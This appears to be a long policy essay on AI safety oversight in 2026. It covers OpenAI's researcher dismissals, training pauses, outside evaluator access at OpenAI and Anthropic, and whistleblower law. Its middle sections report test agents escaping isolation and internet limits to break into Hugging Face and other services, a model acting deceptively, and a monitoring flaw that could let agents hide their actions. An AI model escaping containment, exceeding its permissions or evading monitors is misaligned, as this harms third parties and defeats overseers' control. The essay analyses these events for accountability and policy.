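Her case may be the easiest of the three to settle, because email systems can keep a record of who opened which messages. If she opened one message in September and reported it to the executive minutes later, dismissing her would look very harsh. Her account would be hard to believe if she opened forty messages over several months, all about safety decisions. An independent reviewer could inspect the record without publishing the emails, but would have to allow for how easily someone can open the wrong message in a combined inbox.

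Wang's case also complicates the claim that OpenAI dismissed the three for talking to outside safety groups. She had campaigned for slower development, which could have given the company another motive to dismiss her. But it could also have had a separate, ordinary complaint about her, and announced the three dismissals together because they resulted from the same investigation.

### Model designs and the questions evaluators ask

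The dispute would be difficult even if everyone had acted in good faith. Suppose an evaluator studying an attack by AI agents notices that one agent suddenly changed its plan without writing down a reason. She asks an engineer at the company whether part of the log is missing. Nothing is missing, because the model worked out the change by going through its layers several times before writing its next note. The engineer cannot explain this without revealing a valuable secret, but if he refuses to answer, she may conclude that the company deleted something.

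OpenAI has good reasons to control such conversations. Stealing a model's weights requires copying an enormous file, but anyone who knows a design idea can repeat it elsewhere, and the company cannot get it back. OpenAI also has good reason to worry about spying. The Free Press Journal reports that, not long before, authorities had arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Employees can wrongly believe they have removed every secret from a document, and a company cannot let each of them decide which secrets are safe to share. Secrecy about a design may even help safety. If the danger is that rivals will copy a technique that hides reasoning, leaking how it works makes that easier.

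The strongest argument for OpenAI is that outside oversight depends on confidentiality. Executives who expect every investigation to leak will allow fewer investigations and show investigators less. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak had worried that METR would see too little. If he or Balesni did disclose a secret, they damaged the arrangement they wanted to protect, and OpenAI could fairly have stopped trusting them with it.

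The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers. Their former colleagues know that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs on the same day, and that two of them say it was for talking to outsiders. They do not know which message or document OpenAI considered a violation. If an evaluator asks one of these colleagues ten questions, two of which touch on secret designs, a clear written rule would let him answer eight and refuse two. Without one, he may refuse five to be safe, or send all ten to a lawyer and wait a month. The evaluator then learns less about the model, even though nobody ordered the colleague to keep quiet and most of his answers would reveal no secrets.

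Korbak says that former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. METR could say whether OpenAI's staff have become slower or more guarded in answering its questions, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it encourages criticism. That may usually be true for most staff, but they still cannot learn from this reply what the three researchers did wrong.

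OpenAI could reduce the fear without revealing anything valuable. It says its policies are clear, so it could publish those that applied to staff who dealt with METR and let outsiders judge. It could also name the type of offence, such as sending a design document to a personal account, without describing the design. Privacy is a weak reason for withholding this from the researchers themselves, particularly as Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. If OpenAI expects a lawsuit, however, it might prefer to put as little as possible in writing.

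Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic partly did this in October, when it told employees that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, including the design of its models. Such a rule would not help the engineer answer the question about the missing reasoning, but he would know he had to refuse, and the evaluator would know why.

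### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that in April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Sam Altman five months earlier, and Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. His case resembles Balesni's, since both shared a document with outsiders and maintained that it contained nothing sensitive.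 But Balesni says OpenAI had authorised his conversation with Greenblatt. If so, his dismissal is more worrying for other staff than Aschenbrenner's, because the authorisation should have protected him.

### Reactions since October

METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators had reportedly named as the suspected leaker. Like Redwood Research, METR said it takes confidentiality seriously. California's 16 November lawsuit against OpenAI makes claims about the company's testing of dangerous models but not about its treatment of the three researchers.

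Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. These are the right questions, but individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer them, although a committee with subpoena power could.

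The lawmakers had a reason not to rely on OpenAI's own account. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives had replied that testing needed to move fast for the models to ship on time. Casar had written to OpenAI about safety once before, and the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings.

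## The training pauses and outside evaluators of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed planned work, and both gave outsiders more access than before. No law required either step, so this is the best evidence that AI companies can restrain themselves. But most of the pauses followed a failure, and outsiders usually had to rely on the company's account of when a pause started and ended.

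### The attack on Hugging Face

During a test, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. As OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it was measuring how well several models could break into computer systems, and the models had weaker safeguards than its products have. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways round both restrictions. When some could not solve their tasks, they looked for the answers elsewhere, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face and took some private data. They also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

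OpenAI had missed early warnings. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much this mattered. They closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had got out again. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and four days later OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

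Anthropic, Google and Meta have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Simple mistakes can cause these incidents. OpenAI describes a test at Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates its models, in which the target's invented name happened to match a real website. Irregular had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and the model broke into the real site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

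### What the companies stopped

OpenAI announced its first pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pauses mainly concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Anthropic described its own measures in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

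| Company and date | What it stopped | What could continue | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in its research clusters running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Work that OpenAI cleared case by case | The Hugging Face attack | Lifted gradually; many tasks involving its new model Astra were still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training and tests | The attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks |
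| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Smaller-scale training and tests | The same | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training environments | Training in less risky environments | Followed its models' break-ins during tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Less capable models, and agents testing OpenAI's defences | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October |
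| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | GPT-6 Astra, which it had already released | Tests in which the new model did not reliably stay within its assigned tasks | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new advanced models | Anything short of general release | A need to improve safety | Began in November |

OpenAI also locked away the research model behind most of the attack, which it had never planned to release.

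### When they stopped and when they restarted

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the most impressive, because OpenAI held the model back before it could harm a customer. OpenAI's response to the original Astra was also partly preventive. On 7 August it concluded that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, and it began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work. OpenAI's other pauses began only after a model had got out, although the company says it contained the September incident.

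OpenAI has a poor record of judging when it is safe to restart. It resumed testing in early July, and the attack followed within days. It resumed its largest training run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and about three weeks later a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. At least some of those weaknesses presumably existed when training restarted in August.

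To its credit, OpenAI looked for the weaknesses and published what it found. It also says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors. But no outsider had to agree that the repairs were good enough before training resumed.

Outsiders also could not follow the pauses as they happened. OpenAI described the two-week pause in August in the past tense, apparently after it had ended. It restarted training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its public statements could have believed training was still paused. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because rivals who learn of a pause weeks late have little reason to slow down too.

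METR and Redwood Research had people inside OpenAI for part of the summer. They saw OpenAI expanding its monitoring, which supports one claim in the August post, but their job was to study the monitoring and the attack, not to confirm that training had stopped. A cancelled release is easier to verify because anyone can see whether the model is on sale, though outsiders still cannot see whether staff use it inside the company.

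### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. The pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, or about 4% and 3% of a year. These are real losses in a close race, though neither pause stopped all of the company's research.

The monitoring may cost more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team 20% of a much larger total and, by insiders' accounts, supplied far less. The monitoring might survive budget cuts better, because OpenAI now requires it for its own experiments with powerful models.

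Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. This made another accidental break-in less likely, but it also meant the company learned less about what its models could do.

OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop as well. Agents that take over a developer's research cluster endanger the developer, and customers would not want a model that acts outside its instructions. In the terms of the Responsible Care studies, the 2026 pauses mostly addressed a risk closer to an accident than to pollution, so they are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a danger that fell almost entirely on other people.

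### The letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Staff asked for a slowdown before their chief executives did. "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that Jasmine Wang and many others signed in July, called for an international effort and did not ask any company to slow down alone.

METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. It shocked Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. Days later he resigned publicly and warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

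Anthropic's 2024 promise about non-disparagement clauses should have made Coxon freer to speak than people who left OpenAI before May 2024. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up money by leaving, whether or not he spoke out. His warning was about what researchers believed, so he could give it without revealing Anthropic's confidential test results or plans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and proposed three steps: evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, which it could do alone.

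According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also lists Google DeepMind among the supporters, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump among the opponents. ETV Bharat reported that month that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

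None of the supporters had to slow down as a result. While Meta and the president oppose a slowdown, a chief executive risks little by supporting one that everyone would join. The promise about evaluators was more useful because a company could keep it without waiting for its rivals. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that Altman made a similar promise, offering independent evaluators access like that of employees.

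### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside evaluators were already gaining access before the summer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. In March METR (2026) also described how one of its researchers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. The researcher wrote a 26-page report for Anthropic, but only some METR colleagues could read it, in redacted form.

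The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October goes much further. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and broadly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

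METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can still remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how it designs its models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can tell the public what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

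This last right is important because removals could otherwise mislead readers. Suppose METR writes that Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate for three reasons, and Anthropic removes the second because it concerns the design of a model. If METR could not mention the removal, readers would think there were only two reasons. When METR can say that Anthropic removed an important reason and that it disagrees with the removal, readers know roughly how much they are missing, and Anthropic has to defend its decision.

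The exception for model design is still serious because whether people can monitor a model may depend on its design, as the argument over Astra's hidden reasoning showed. The company says design details are especially likely to leak. METR may therefore be able to report that a model has become harder to monitor without being able to explain why.

METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans three levels of access. At the lowest, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. It would therefore be misleading for Anthropic to describe all its outside reviews as equally independent.

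### What METR and Redwood could do at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders access twice during the summer, on tighter terms. In the first inquiry, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, as they explain in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They mostly studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

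Several readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected that this was too narrow. The agents had been misbehaving since May and took over OpenAI's research cluster after 13 July. The investigators could not question the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either. The investigators also had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the records, although agents running one of those models had taken part in the attack. In one case the model's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators caught and reported this, but they could not have reread all the records themselves.

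OpenAI first planned for two days, but invited the investigators back twice when they needed more data. That counts in its favour, as does the finished report, which alarmed many people and was probably not good publicity.

In OpenAI's second exercise, a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested how well OpenAI monitored its own agents. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and the computers they used could not leave the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

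METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated only 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. These figures describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. The company says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has checked the fixes.

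OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended, and OpenAI was allowed to remove sensitive information from it. METR has said that OpenAI did redact some findings, but the evaluators could not independently disclose what was missing. They accepted these terms because the pilot was meant to test deep access, not to provide full public transparency, and said they expected future evaluations to be more open.

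### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR's 5 November report on Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter even when a company cooperates. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI had caused most of the acceleration.

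Outsiders could not have worked this out from Anthropic's products. Anthropic's system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's corresponding estimate was 1.9 because it could include models that the company had not released. A pause in releases may therefore do little to slow a company down, because its unreleased models can still help staff build the next ones.

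But under the terms of this study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, admitted "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

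That is a reasonable argument for hiding a recipe, but it also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets, as McCandlish acknowledged. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question METR is unsure about. McCandlish said the study began well before the October arrangement and was separate from it, so the next comparable report should show whether the new limits on redaction work. If Anthropic again removes most of the best evidence, it will have to show that the evidence falls within the narrower categories or explain why those categories have widened.

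The findings could also matter for the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy about models that could double the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as writing that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. This is not quite settled, because the policy compares progress with the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR used a later period in which progress may have been unusually slow. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy. METR can embarrass the company if that analysis is unconvincing, but it cannot declare the threshold crossed on Anthropic's behalf.

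METR was working inside Anthropic when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and its report found that the company was speeding up. Amodei had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone, so he did not break a promise, but his essay is poor evidence of restraint at Anthropic.

### Who can publish, who pays and who can end it

The terms for outside evaluators have improved unevenly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post.

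| Evaluation | What the company could stop METR publishing | What METR told readers, or could tell them, about gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The whole post, which needed OpenAI's approval | That OpenAI had reviewed and approved it |
| Hugging Face attack, August | Information that OpenAI redacted | That nothing else important to its conclusions was missing, except where it said so |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | That OpenAI had a right to redact, but not independently what it had removed |
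| Anthropic's research speed, November | Any non-public information | That most of the key evidence was missing |
| Employee-level access at Anthropic, from October | Limited categories, such as customer data and some model designs | What kind of information was missing, and whether METR agreed |

METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. The free use can be valuable. METR estimated that the investigation in the Hugging Face report used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's expense. But METR's *Updates* says METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could have paid that bill with less than 1% of the money.

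METR cannot buy access to a company's internal records in the same way. One LessWrong commenter argued that OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by inviting nobody to the next investigation, and that METR therefore could not be fully independent. This is a fair worry about any evaluator that wants to be invited back. METR did publish findings that embarrassed both companies, which is some evidence against the worry, but outsiders cannot know whether it softened anything.

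Companies reasonably worry that evaluators might take their secrets to a competitor. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with employee-level access to several rival companies would be an attractive target.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison fits what METR can see, but a bank cannot remove its inspectors, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. So far OpenAI has offered its closest access only for limited periods, though in late October it said it would soon announce continuing work with outside organisations. If either company later ended such an arrangement, it would lose some credibility, particularly if the evaluators were free to say why they had left.

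## Laws that back company promises and protect staff who speak

Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, because it gave that access voluntarily. A few laws now limit that kind of freedom. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. It also protects some employees who report danger.

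### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* in September 2025. The law covers frontier developers, which Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* describes as companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

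Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. It has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish the results of the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carry out under the framework;
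- send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The framework must describe, among other things, the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. SB 53 does not set these thresholds. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that helps novices through more than half the steps of making a dangerous virus. If the company releases a model that helps them through 60%, the attorney general can sue the company. If the framework had promised only "appropriate precautions", the same release might not violate it. The law therefore makes precise promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

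Companies can also change their promises. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic could therefore still withdraw its pledge to pause, as it did eight weeks after the law took effect, as long as it published its reasons.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. If releasing a model three weeks early would earn a company $30 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

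### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

OpenAI's agents broke into another company six months after California's SB 53 took effect, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, on the news site Mission Local).

SB 53 treats the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody is killed or injured. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model that deceives its developer to get around its controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier draft covered more incidents, but late amendments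 limited some categories to those that cause harm.

This gap is serious because a break-in that hurts nobody is the kind of warning a regulator would want. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In August OpenAI itself asked California to require that models be monitored, during training and testing, for conduct that could breach another company's security. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a "surprising 180". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* more carefully calls it a change of emphasis, since OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom had warned about the cost of fragmented regulation without mentioning SB 53.

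### The complaints against OpenAI

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

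Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI may always have meant this, but if a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release, the framework hardly restrains it. A court could decide what the words meant, but only if the attorney general brought a case.

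The second complaint concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. In it, the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

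OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and said the new document explains how its practices match regulatory requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, but weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about what it had to publish. Neither complaint has led to a publicly known penalty.

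The claims California announced when it sued OpenAI in November rest on laws that are much older than SB 53 and let the state ask for more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that the company had allegedly assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. If a court agrees with Bonta, a voluntary promise could become expensive to break even where no AI law covers it. In August, other states had warned OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated consumer-protection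 law.

### Which employees SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower section covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons, but probably not an engineer on the billing system who sees an alarming message. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but late amendments removed them.

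A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows either a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act by the company. She may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem, but the act does not list journalists or outside evaluators. The company may not punish her for such a report, or make or enforce a contract that would prevent it, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) explains.

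Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company has to update an employee who uses it every month on its investigation and report to its directors and officers every quarter, leaving out any officer whom the report accuses. Because the company runs the channel, it falls short of the one that the 2024 "right to warn" letter requested.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can temporarily block the retaliation, and it can award her legal fees if she wins. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, that burden of proof could force an employer to produce evidence it would rather keep private, but only if the employee had made a protected report.

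The San Francisco Public Press calls the act's protection an illusion because it leaves out thousands of staff and applies to so few dangers. The first criticism is fair, but the second goes slightly too far. Covered employees can also report a breach of the act, and a company that ignores its own framework commits one even if nobody is in danger. Luskin (2025) thinks the protections are inadequate but welcomes the secure reporting channel and the duty to tell staff about their rights. California's general whistleblower law still protects all employees, including those the act leaves out, but only when they report illegal conduct.

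### Britain, the European Union and a bill in Congress

Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. She must reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a crime or a risk to even one person's health or safety. The lifelong ban on criticism in Google DeepMind's British contracts therefore cannot stop a protected disclosure, though the section does not affect the ban on other criticism.

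In the European Union, the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive also covers contractors and former staff, and lets whistleblowers go directly to the authorities. If an employer then punishes them, it must prove it had another reason.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect employees and contractors who tell the government, Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Protection for reporting such a failure is the most valuable, because few AI dangers break a federal law. Staff could not sign away their rights under the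 bill.

### Three employees

The table shows how these laws would treat a researcher who speaks out in three different ways.

| | She publicly criticises a lawful military contract | She tells an outside evaluator about a danger | She reports a hidden danger to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if her job concerns safety incidents and the danger is catastrophic or the company broke the act |
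| Britain | Usually not protected | Protected if her employer's procedure allows it, or if she meets stricter conditions | Protected if the regulator officially handles such reports |
| European Union | Not protected | Usually not protected | Protected if the danger involves a breach of the AI Act |
| Proposed US act | Not protected | Not protected | Protected |

These laws offer almost no protection to an employee who criticises her company's military contract. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. In Britain she might argue that a weapon endangers somebody's safety, but she would need to disclose facts, and the conditions are much stricter for telling the public than for telling a regulator. In California, an older law that limits employers' control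 over their staff's political activities might help her. Otherwise she depends on her contract and her employer's tolerance. Sofia Liguori was in roughly this position when she criticised Google on television.

Suppose the second researcher discovers that her company's monitoring system misses a quarter of what its agents do. In California, SB 53 protects her if she tells her manager or the attorney general, provided she reasonably believes the problem creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the act. It does not protect her if she gives the same facts to METR, which might understand them better. If she told both METR and the attorney general, only her report to the attorney general would be protected. British law treats a disclosure to an outsider as one made to the employer if it follows a procedure the employer has authorised. A company that named METR in its whistleblowing policy could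 therefore give its British staff legal protection for talking to METR. An American company can only promise its staff in writing that it won't punish them for doing so.

The third researcher has the best protection, but it still depends heavily on details. If her company hid a flaw that could injure 20 people, the harm would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would need to show that the company had also broken the act, perhaps by misleading the public about its safeguards. In Britain, a danger to 20 people would be more than enough, but no single regulator is responsible for AI, so she would have to work out which existing one handles that kind of danger. If she chose the wrong one, she might have to meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures.

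### Between a company's promise and a government agency

SB 53 does not require anyone outside a company to check that the company follows its framework. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required outside auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted frameworks inspired by SB 53, and that Illinois also requires independent audits. An audit would help in a case like OpenAI's missing risk tiers, because the auditor could ask for them, but it would help less if a company's framework promised very little.

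Other proposals would have a private body do the checking under public supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and which polices them under SEC supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

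Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of them former government AI officials, note that three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. The plan would put the new body under the SEC, which seems an odd supervisor for tests of biological and cyber risks. Fortune (2026) explains that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. The White House accord that followed in September did not create such a body.

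FINRA works because a broker who deals with the public generally has to belong to it, and it can fine or expel members. A voluntary version for AI would lack that power. It could warn the public about a developer that refused to submit its model, but could not keep the model off the market. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei instead wants a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the first day. The two ideas could be combined, with a private body testing models and an agency able to act on the results, much as the nuclear industry's inspectors rely on the federal regulator.

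California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have encouraged AI developers to get certified without requiring it. The attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify developers, and a certified developer would have had a defence if sued for injury or property damage. But if developers could choose among several certifiers, the certifiers might compete by being lenient, and victims of a badly certified model would find it harder to win compensation. The plan therefore depended on the attorney general being willing to withdraw a certifier's licence.

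### Slow laws, captured laws and newcomers

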